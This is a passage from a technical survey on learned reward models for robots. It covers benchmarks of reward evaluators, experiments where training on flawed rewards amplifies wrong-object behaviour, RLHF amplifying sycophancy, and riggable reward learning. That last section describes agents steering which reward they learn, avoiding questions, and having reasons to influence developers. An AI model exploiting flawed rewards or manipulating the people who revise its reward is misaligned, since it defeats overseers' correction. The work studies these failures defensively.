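Robometer also became much better at ranking after tuning on about 11,000 recordings of failures and corrections from another collection, with its τ on that collection rising from 0.44 to 0.80. A robot deployed in an unprepared environment would have no such recordings, so 0.44 is the better guide to how Robometer would perform there.

### RRM-Bench-1K: separating success from its usual signs

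Liang, Lin and colleagues designed RRM-Bench-1K around situations in which misleading cues do not match real success. The benchmark, which accompanies their November 2026 survey, contains 1,117 videos of learned policies running on real robots, covering 52 tasks, five kinds of robot and up to three cameras. For each execution, annotators marked when the robot achieved or lost something the task required. A program turned these marks into a reference score that falls when the robot undoes its own work.

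Four sets of videos, called contrast suites, test different mistakes:

- **Action without effect.** The robot goes through the motions, for instance by wiping with an empty gripper, but the required change does not happen.
- **Broken constraints.** The robot handles an object competently but chooses the wrong object or destination, leaves one out or ignores the required order.
- **Lost achievements.** The robot completes part of the task and then undoes it.
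- **Hidden evidence.** The camera does not show whether the task succeeded.

The second suite comes closest to testing for misgeneralized goals because it includes wrong-object failures. The study tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialized reward models, seven general vision-language models, and one model that returns probabilities for fixed answers.

#### Scores for whole attempts

The best evaluators judged whole attempts well. In 28 tasks where some executions got further than others, Liang, Lin and colleagues checked whether the most complete execution received the highest final score. It did in 85 percent of cases with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and in 75 percent with Flora-Rewarder, a specialized model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 44 percent for random choice. Final scores were also a good filter. Of the tenth of executions that Robometer scored highest, all were fully complete, compared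 with 93 percent for RoboReward and 47 percent for a random selection.

Another measure, false credit, bears more directly on Δ. It is the share of failed executions that scored at least as high as the median complete execution of the same task. On 34 failures from the first two suites, false credit was 3 percent for Flora-Rewarder, 6 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 percent for Robometer. These are one, two and three executions, so the order of the three models means little. False credit was much higher for the weaker models, at 50 percent for VLAC-Cut, a specialized model trained on failures and recoveries, and 72 percent for VLAC-8B.

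Premise 1 is therefore plausible for the best evaluators when they give one score at the end of an attempt. It is much less plausible for evaluators such as VLAC-8B, which often score a failure as highly as a typical success.

#### Scores for each moment

Rewards that guide a policy at every step have to fall when the robot loses ground. To test this, the researchers compared successive moments one second apart. The reference score rose in about 90 percent of the 17,381 steps where it changed, and fell in 1,702. Precision is the share of an evaluator's predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that it predicted. The falling F1 combines them:

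F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The metric is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for an evaluator that never correctly predicts a fall. The table gives results from a single camera, and its last column covers only the broken-constraints suite. The general models received all the frames of a video in order and scored each one.

| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's τ | Falling F1 | Falling F1, broken constraints |
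|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
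| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The first row is a control that ignores the video and reports elapsed time. It beats every evaluator on VOC, which confirms that VOC cannot show whether a reward follows the task. RoboReward filters whole attempts very well, but its five-point scale is too coarse to register most changes, so its score stayed the same in about three quarters of the steps. 17 of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most executions that went backwards or ended incomplete.

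No evaluator reliably detected falls in task progress, and detection depended heavily on the cause. General models predicted a fall much more often after the robot dropped an object than they did overall. After the robot put something in the wrong place, they predicted a fall hardly more often than at other times. When scoring whole videos, they caught at most 6 percent of the 54 misplacements. In one execution, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion when the robot released a product into the wrong basket. Specialized models, including Robometer, did somewhat better, but none caught more than half of the misplacements.

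Dropping an object looks like a setback in any task, but putting it in the wrong place looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. An agent with a misgeneralized goal would also appear to make smooth progress, so a reward for each step could encourage it throughout the task. The low false credit of the best models is compatible with this, because a score can rise at a wrong placement and still end below the score of a true success.

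Lost achievements were easier to detect. Robometer detected 55 percent of the 66 declines that followed a lost achievement, and RoboReward detected none, though these declines came from only seven executions. The study plots the scores of nine evaluators for a robot that knocked over the shelf while putting books away. Five of the scores fell almost to zero, while VLAC-Cut's ended higher than before.

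#### Missing evidence

None of the 27 evaluators could indicate that the view was insufficient for a judgment. Hiding the decisive part of the scene made 24 of the 26 evaluators tested on single cameras less accurate. The researchers also gave the seven general models pairs of successive images from 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, and asked whether the robot had moved closer to its goal. Six of the models reported progress in 55 to 99 percent of the steps.

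The wording of the question partly explains this. The models had to choose between closer and further away, even for ambiguous images, so they could not decline to answer. When they scored whole videos instead, their scores barely changed, which is sensible if nothing is visible. The result therefore shows that the interface lacked an option to decline, which some models might use well if they had it. For now, a robot could still receive reward for placing an object that its camera never clearly showed.

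More cameras can help. GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly better at judging the direction of change from three synchronized views than from one. But a policy can still reach states that no camera shows. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiment, for example, the peg's position at the end of the socket was not visible.

### Whether better models will close the gap

These results may improve, because general models are improving fast and a reward model built on a better one should benefit. The study contains evidence for this. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Terra on every measure in the table, and its falling F1 was two thirds higher, even though it ran with less reasoning effort. Among Anthropic's models, falling F1 rose from 0.12 for Haiku to 0.35 for Opus. These differences are large, and nothing in the study suggests that scores have reached a ceiling.

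Liang, Lin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scale alone will not close the gaps. They compared smaller and larger versions of the same specialized models. Moving to the larger version changed Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls, by between −0.007 and +0.027. This is good evidence about adding parameters while the training recipe stays much the same, but weaker evidence about new generations of general models, which differ in much more than size.

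The broken-constraints column is a stronger reason for caution. Opus and Sol are far better than the weaker models in their families at detecting falls in general, but both score only 0.11 on this suite. Models have so far improved much less at detecting competent mistakes than at detecting visible accidents. VLAC-Cut scores 0.23 on the same suite, although it is worse than both Opus and Sol at ranking whole attempts. Training on labelled failures may therefore help with this weakness in a way that general ability has not yet.

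How engineers use a model also matters. Gemini 3.8 Flash's Macro-F1 was 0.53 when it scored shuffled frames, 0.56 when it scored them in order, and 0.62 when it compared successive pairs. That range is larger than any gain from using a larger version of a specialized model. Liang, Lin and colleagues suggest combining such comparisons with explicit checks of each requirement, such as whether the object is in the basket named in the instruction. When a wrong goal shows up as a wrong object or place, this combination seems a more direct remedy than waiting for a larger model.

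Even a better agreement rate would apply only to the kind of attempt on which researchers measured it, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. They cite one evaluator whose accuracy differed by eight points between recorded videos and artificially generated videos of the same tasks. Training creates a further difference because it pushes the policy towards behaviour the reward overrates. The attempts in these benchmarks came from policies that were not trained to raise the evaluators' scores.

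### GIFT: inferring what the demonstrations were for

Amin and colleagues' GIFT keeps a small learned reward fixed and uses a language model to translate each new situation into a familiar one, rather than training a reward on ever more data. In their example, a robot that has learned to pack a bag from demonstrations with a paintbrush then faces molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. A vision model would match the paintbrush to the scrubber because they look alike, and a text model would match it to the toothbrush because the words are similar. If the owner wants to pack art supplies, however, the right match is the clay.

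GIFT works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives descriptions of demonstrations that a person prefers, alongside other ways of moving through the same scene, such as the shortest path. It infers the intent that explains the difference, for example "pack art supplies".
2. In a new scene, GPT-4o uses this intent to decide whether each object plays the same role as an object from training. If it does, GIFT substitutes the familiar object. If not, it marks the new one as a distractor.
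3. The original reward scores the translated attempt.

If f is the translation under the inferred intent and R_θ is the learned reward, the score for a new attempt ξ′ is

R̃(ξ′) = R_θ(f(ξ′))

Only f has to cope with the new objects, so neither R_θ nor the language model needs retraining.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with objects that were absent from training, drawn from a pool of more than 50. They measured how often the reward picked the attempt the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 7 percent on two simpler tasks, carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill, and by 20 percent on packing a bag and filling a drawer. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without giving it an intent. The comparison with GPT-4o shows that inferring the intent helped beyond the language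 model's general knowledge. On a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone as a valuable.

This addresses premise 1 more directly than higher average accuracy does, because it requires identifying which feature of the demonstrations mattered, which the CoinRun agent got wrong. There is some reason to expect language models to do this well, since GPT-4 often recognized that Nait El Barj and Sautory's mouse might be learning the cheese's location instead of the cheese. However, Amin and colleagues' experiments used GIFT to rank and plan attempts, not to retrain a policy that had already learned the wrong goal.

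GIFT also needs a list of the objects in the scene, and in practice a vision system would have to supply this and could make mistakes. Amin and colleagues give a guarantee that the translation cannot distort the reward by much, provided that the reward changes smoothly with similarity. If K is the similarity between a new situation and its translation, and L is the most the reward can change per unit of dissimilarity, the error at each step is at most

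L(1 − K)

But the language model assigns K from the intent it has inferred, and GIFT uses only the values 0 and 1. Whenever the model classifies a case as a match, K is 1 and the bound is zero, even if the match is wrong.

The inferred intent is therefore the weak point. Packing a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies", which would include the clay, and "set aside painting supplies", which would not. The demonstrations may not show which one the person meant, and GIFT cannot indicate uncertainty or decline to answer. Amin and colleagues propose that a later version ask the user.

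## How training on a flawed reward can strengthen a wrong goal

Training on a reward makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores highly by mistake. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on rewards from Robometer and RoboReward, then checked the results against the simulator's record of every object's position. The trained policies completed their task more often but also acted on the wrong object more often.

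### Success and wrong-object failures rising together

A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it was already partly open. Luo and colleagues counted a wrong-object failure when the arm opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and did not complete the task. The policy controlling the arm had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Of 512 test attempts, 17.2 percent succeeded and 14.1 percent were wrong-object failures. In most of the remaining attempts, the arm made little progress.

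Each training run then gave the policy 5,040 practice attempts. In the first set of runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate, at the last image, of the probability that the task had succeeded. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
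| Robometer, success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on true completion raised only the success rate, since the 1.6-point change in the other outcome is within the 3.6-point margin of error. Every run on a learned reward raised both outcomes. The task, starting policy and training method were the same in all runs, so the difference must come from the reward. Robometer's published recipe also ends an attempt as soon as the success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, that threshold would have ended 89 percent of wrong-object failures and counted them as successes, compared with 73 percent of real successes.

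Luo and colleagues also tested a second starting policy, which had already trained on both reward models. They compared its attempts before and after five more training runs on Robometer's score, with the same starting conditions each time. The policy became better at opening drawers, but hardly any better at choosing the right one. Among failures that didn't involve the wrong object, training turned 302 into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures. Only 50 wrong-object failures became successes, while 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

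The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues tested the first starting policy, and three of the policies trained on each reward, on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2 percent and the true-completion policies in 10.0 percent. The gap between the two rewards is 14.2 percentage points (95 percent interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with true completion, but there were too few trials to be sure of these gains.

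### Which outcomes become more common

A short calculation explains how both outcomes can grow at once. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces attempt τ, and π(τ) the probability after training. A common training objective adds up the expected reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) )

The second sum is the KL divergence between the two policies, and β sets how much each unit of it costs. A small β therefore means strong optimization. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another cannot raise the total, so the quantity

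r(τ) − β log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) )

must be the same for every attempt. Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the old probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

In the following illustrative example, the starting frequencies are close to those of the drawer policy, but every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score, and β is 0.2.

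| Outcome | Before | Score | e^(score/β) | Before × factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.60 | 20.1 | 3.41 | 44% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.58 | 18.2 | 2.54 | 32% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 2.7 | 1.88 | 24% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 7.83. Successes and wrong-object failures both more than double, even though the reward scores successes higher. An accurate reward would score wrong-object failures at 0.20, like any other failure, and the same calculation would then give 60 percent successes, 7 percent wrong-object failures and 33 percent other failures.

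An outcome grows if it outscores the attempts it competes with. Under weak optimization, the new frequency of outcome c is approximately

p_new(c) ≈ p_old(c) [ 1 + (r̄_c − r̄) / β ]

where r̄_c is the outcome's average score and r̄ is the average over all attempts. In the example r̄ is 0.32, so successes and wrong-object failures both lie well above it.

Premise 1 therefore requires more than a positive Δ, the average score for pursuing the intended goal minus the average for pursuing the wrong one. In the example, Δ is 0.02, and the ratio of successes to wrong-object failures rises from 1.2 to 1.3. But Δ controls only that ratio. When many attempts achieve neither goal and score poorly, training can double the share of attempts that pursue the wrong goal even as the ratio rises.

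As optimization gets stronger, success can rise and then fall. Suppose the reward scores wrong-object failures slightly higher than successes, at 0.60 and 0.58. At a β of 0.2, success still rises from 17 to 40 percent, and wrong-object failures rise to 36 percent. Wrong-object failures make up 69 percent of attempts at a β of 0.02 and 98 percent at 0.005. Luo and colleagues saw this effect in a simpler version of the drawer task, in which training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that the policy turns into movements. In one run, training with Robometer's reward concentrated the choice on the highest-scoring patterns. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

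The drawer training in the main experiment limited the size of each update and did not apply the penalty directly, so the rule only approximates its effect. To test the rule, Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's 512 attempts by their Robometer scores, choosing β to match the rise in average score that training had produced. The calculation predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, success actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. The rule correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the increase in failures, probably because reweighting only changes how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, while real training also creates new ones.

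Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same mathematics to explain why training a language model on human preferences can make it more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If p is the initial frequency of such agreement, the change in frequency is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference between the average of e^(r/β) for agreeing answers and the average for other answers. This difference is positive when raters like agreement. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training by reweighting hardly affects behaviour that the initial model almost never or almost always shows. An assistant that already tells users what they want to hear in some conversations would therefore be at much greater risk of becoming more sycophantic than one that never does.

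### Why the usual checks pass

Engineers commonly check that a reward model distinguishes successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

The usual measure of the first is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.85, which looks good. But only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures, and the total is a weighted average over the two groups:

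0.85 ≈ (72/424) × 0.54 + (352/424) × 0.91

Robometer separated successes from the other failures very well (AUROC 0.91), but it separated them from wrong-object failures barely better than chance (0.54). The many easy cases raised the overall AUROC, which hid the failure that training then amplified. With the second starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not, yet its overall AUROC was 0.81. In 13 of the 16 attempts it scored highest in that study, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

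Luo and colleagues traced the fault by scoring the same images with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every score dropped to about 0.01, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. RoboReward-8B had the same error. Both models' scores depended on whether a drawer had opened, but very little on which one.

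A robot's success rate can rise even when a flawed reward reinforces the wrong behaviour. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a robot arm with Robometer, the reward model they developed, and the arm learned to avoid moving the wrong object, reaching a success rate of 85 percent. The result was less encouraging with another reward model, RoboReward, which gave top scores for the wrong object and so reinforced incorrect behaviour. The arm's success rate still rose from 20 to 55 percent, which would have looked like a good result without the comparison with Robometer.

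A success rate exposes cruder exploitation. *SOLE-R1* (2026) had robot policies learn 40 tasks from random movements, with no demonstrations and no reward except a model's estimate of progress. When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the estimates, many policies reached high estimated progress without completing the task. Policies trained with the specialized SOLE-R1 model succeeded at least 50 percent of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. When SOLE-R1 failed, it was usually because its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. Training it only on expert videos made exploitation much more common, because it then gave overly high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal. A true measure of success would have stayed low in all these failures, whereas on the drawer task it rose, and only a separate count of wrong-object failures showed the problem.

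### Predicting the effect before training

Luo and colleagues also tested the rule on a task where they could write down its predictions in advance. A simulated robot had to place a bright red target cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube next to it. Half of the robot's demonstrations stacked the target and half stacked the decoy, and the initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore competed with stacking the target, and the test depended on which scored higher.

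When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second of the two positions, whichever cube the robot stacked. The rule therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the target was there. In a third arrangement, the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the target better, and the policy preferred the same position with either decoy. The combined scores for the two decoys favoured the target's position, so the rule predicted no increase.

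| Arrangement | Predicted increase | Wrong-object stacks before | After training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | No | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated wrong-object stacks, so the policy was able to learn the right choice. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 percent.

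The good results in the second arrangement may not mean that the policy learned the intended goal. Robometer's bias toward one position happened to match the instruction, so the policy may have learned to take the cube from the second position rather than to take the bright red cube. The researchers tested each policy in the arrangement it had trained in, and in this arrangement both rules lead to the same stack. A general correction would also require the policy to pick the target after someone swapped the cubes. Training with the same reward model in the first arrangement produced 69 percent wrong-object stacks, which suggests that the policy might fail that test.

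### A check on the initial policy's attempts

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that engineers can run before training. The engineers run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all of them with the proposed reward. The check predicts that training will make wrong-object failures more common if their average score is higher than the average for all attempts in the drawer task, or for correct stacks in the stacking task.

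The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It correctly predicted the result in nine studies, including two of the repair described below, and seven of the predictions came before training. It also appears to work with real images. In videos of the initial policy on the physical robot, Robometer scored wrong-object failures 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials.

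For a deployed agent, the check has a more basic limitation because someone has to recognize the wrong goal before labeling it. Continued training was appealing partly because designers would not have to foresee every way a goal could go wrong. Watching a few hundred attempts is easier than foreseeing every such failure, and a person would soon notice an agent running past coins. But a policy whose wrong goal shows only in rare situations could still pass, because the sampled attempts might not include any of those situations.

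The check also covers only one policy in one setting, so its averages may no longer apply after the robot moves to another kitchen or long training produces new behaviour. Someone also has to work out which attempts compete with each other. In the first stacking arrangement, comparing wrong-object stacks with all attempts would have given the right prediction for the wrong reason, because the policy was mainly choosing between two cubes.

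Engineers can add a second check during training. Wan and colleagues propose scoring early and late versions of the policy with a panel of evaluators that it never trained on. If Δ_proxy is the gain according to the training reward and Δ_panel is the gain according to the panel, the ratio

Δ_panel / Δ_proxy

shows how much of the improvement the panel confirms. This helps only if the evaluators make different mistakes. RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-object failures on the drawer task the same average score, 0.95, so it would probably have confirmed much of Robometer's false gain.

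### Removing credit for the wrong object

When the check predicts a problem, weaker training is not enough. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so weaker training only delayed them. Getting Robometer scores for both drawers and subtracting one from the other made the ranking worse. A small classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts raised success by about 16 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but this method requires a source of labels.

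Their other repair needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the computer restores the scene at each of the eight moments that Robometer sees. It leaves the robot and the named object where they were and puts every other object back in its starting position. It then renders new images for Robometer to score. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so the attempt no longer looks like progress.

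On the drawer task, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for successes stayed at about 0.6. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged, a result similar to that of training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done harm, wrong-object stacks fell from 20 percent to zero, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the original Robometer policies.

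The researchers ran two control experiments. In the first, they rendered the scene again without putting anything back. Wrong-object failures still increased, so the new images alone did not explain the improvement. In the second, they gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. The drawer policy's successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of the original 88 successes.

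The repair depends on a simulator that tracks every object's position and can move each one back. The policies on the physical robot had done all their training in simulation. A robot that keeps training in an unfamiliar kitchen has only its camera images, so it would need a model that could reliably reconstruct the scene or edit the images. The system also has to identify the objects named in the instruction. The repair targets one type of mistake. If the robot puts the right book on the wrong shelf, the new images leave the book there because the instruction names it, and the reward model still has to detect the wrong shelf. Tasks that require moving unnamed objects, such as clearing a table, would need a different method.

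Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on more examples of the right action on the wrong object. Robometer was already trained on mismatched videos and instructions, but a video of an unrelated task is much easier to reject than a video of the right action on the neighbouring drawer.

### Freezing the reward or updating it

Errors in a frozen reward remain for as long as the policy trains on it. An alternative is to keep improving the reward along with the policy.

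Demo2Reward, the method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), uses a few demonstrations before practice begins to improve the wording of the task instruction given to a frozen vision-language model. This led to better policies in simulation and on a real robot. However, the new wording could fit the demonstrations too closely and work less well if visual conditions change before practice. It would also do little to correct a misgeneralized goal if the demonstrations fitted both that goal and the intended one.

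Engineers can also retrain the reward model between rounds of policy training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this on a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they used the larger reward model to compare the latest policy's answers, trained a smaller reward model on these comparisons, and then trained the policy on the smaller model's reward. Over the rounds, the smaller model's ratings came to match the larger model's more closely, especially when it was trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the policy still exploited the smaller model to some extent after the fourth.

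Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, even though the reward had improved. A continually trained agent normally continues from its latest weights. Restarting it would discard what it had learned since deployment and bring back its misgeneralized goal, although training on the improved reward might then correct that goal.

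Updating a reward while the agent is pursuing it creates a different risk. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that does not know its correct reward function R and learns about it from its history h of actions and observations. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

The agent can increase this by doing well according to R, or by steering its history so that it learns an R that is easier to satisfy.

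Armstrong, Leike and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward it should expect to learn. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. The mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The child gets a higher value by asking the mother, and so in effect chooses the reward. Even if asking her took away 1 point under both rewards, the child would still ask her, because 9 is more than 1.

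They trained agents on this problem in a small grid world. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Without an answer, the learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so the agent went straight for the banker's money. It expected a value of 4.9 but received −0.1 under the correct reward. A deployed assistant could similarly avoid asking a question if the likely answer would make its reward harder to earn.

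An agent can still manipulate what it learns to pursue even if it can't change the average reward it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. The rewarded outcome is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, but the program will choose the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, calling a learning process uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change.

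A reward can meet this standard by depending on what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write down in an hour can write it down itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. But developers would have to settle a great deal in advance to make such a reward work, and the researchers note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Cursor's developers fixed their coding agent by rewriting its reward after it misbehaved. If developers could do the same with a sufficiently capable planner, it would have a reason to influence them.

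How serious this is depends on the agent. The agents in these examples can take into account how their actions will affect what they learn, but a robot arm that folds cloth has no model of how engineers update its reward. The more immediate danger is that it will exploit a frozen reward. For such robots, a sensible compromise is to freeze the reward during each round of practice and let people revise it between rounds, using labelled attempts that include some where the robot competently does the wrong thing. An assistant that talks to the people who judge it could still manipulate them under this compromise.

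### When a wrong goal is corrected, strengthened or replaced

The drawer policy failed mostly through incompetence, and it opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven. An agent with an established misgeneralized goal would pursue that goal most of the time. Suppose a CoinRun agent in levels with moved coins runs past the coin in 90 percent of attempts and gets it in the other 10 percent. There are no other failures to replace, so only the difference in scores matters:

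new odds of getting the coin = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

When β is 0.2 and Δ is 0.02, as in the drawer example, the share of attempts that get the coin rises only from 10 to 11 percent. With a truthful reward of 1 for the coin and 0 otherwise, it rises to 94 percent. Training therefore corrects a wrong goal when the intended goal earns more reward than the wrong one by a margin that is large compared with β. The new behaviour must also pass the test for a general correction in other levels.

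The wrong goal grows stronger if the behaviour it produces outscores the other attempts on average. This happens if Δ is negative, but it can also happen if Δ is positive. Suppose the agent runs past the coin in 80 percent of attempts, gets it in 10 percent and dies early in 10 percent, and these outcomes score 0.58, 0.60 and 0.20 respectively. The same rule raises the wrong behaviour to 86 percent and the intended behaviour to 12 percent, because both replace early deaths. The agent becomes more skilful and collects slightly more coins, but it also runs past them more often.

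Training can also remove a misgeneralized goal without instilling the intended one. If the reward model gives its highest score to an agent that stands near anything yellow, enough training could stop the agent from running right and teach it to look for yellow objects. The problem would then be reward misspecification, because the agent would be doing what the reward model scores highly, whereas the original goal came from generalizing badly from a correct reward. The policies that exploited GPT-5's progress estimates had the same problem, but they started from random movements, so training had not replaced an earlier goal.

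If training on a flawed reward strengthened the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, the agent would score well on that reward while still missing the coin. Developers would then have to change the reward before further training could correct the goal.

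## Whether the policy gathers the experience that would correct it

Even a perfectly accurate reward cannot correct a goal if the policy never produces experience that shows the difference (premise 2). Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the policy tries, and the mathematics of the update shows why. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study policies with a separate weight θ(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. A higher weight makes the action more likely. If V is the total reward the policy can expect, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the policy gradient

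∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is how often the policy visits the situation, with later visits counting less, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes the action there. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward follows from the action than from the policy's average behaviour in that situation. The update multiplies these quantities, so it almost vanishes if any of them is close to zero. A correction can therefore fail because the policy rarely tries the intended behaviour, because it avoids the situations where its goal and the intended one would earn different rewards, or because both goals earn the same reward.

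### Behaviour the policy rarely tries

Suppose a CoinRun agent gets the moved coin in 1 percent of its attempts and runs past it in the rest. Ten successes would take about 1,000 attempts. If it gets the coin in only 0.01 percent of attempts, ten successes would take about 100,000. A simulator can run that many quickly. For a robot that needs ten seconds per attempt, 1,000 attempts take almost three hours and 100,000 take more than eleven days, not counting resets. Each training run in the drawer experiments had 5,040 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, a run of that length has a 60 percent chance of containing no successes.

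*Zero Collapse* (2026) points out that REINFORCE, the update rule of the simple agent in Hubinger's argument, gets no learning signal in that case. An agent with a critic can still learn that running right earns less than predicted, but this does not direct it towards the coin.

A few successes may not be enough either. In an earlier example, a flawed reward gave 0.58 to running past the coin, 0.60 to getting it and 0.20 to dying early, and these outcomes made up 80, 10 and 10 percent of attempts. The average score is 0.544. If each outcome counts as one action, the policy gradient is proportional to

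- getting the coin: 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.544) = 0.0056
- running past it: 0.80 × (0.58 − 0.544) = 0.0288

Training pushes five times as hard towards the wrong behaviour because it is eight times as common. At first, the policy even gets the coin slightly less often, although doing so has the highest score. Mei and colleagues show how much the starting point matters with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training finds the best option quickly if the policy initially chooses them 5, 1 and 94 percent of the time, but not if the first two percentages are swapped. They prove that training with exact gradients eventually finds the best option. However, *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) presents a problem in which the weight of the best action falls throughout early training. A neural network may get past this phase sooner because it shares parameters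 between situations and can learn from related behaviour, but a robot also has to estimate its gradients from a limited number of attempts.

A reward model's accuracy therefore does not show how well it will teach a particular policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still teach extremely slowly if it gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. The same model may teach another policy well. In some of their experiments, a less accurate reward that gave the likely answers more widely spaced scores produced a better policy than the true reward did. This is another reason to prefer progress scores to yes/no rewards when success is rare, although progress scores may also give partial credit for pursuing the wrong goal.

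### Situations the policy avoids

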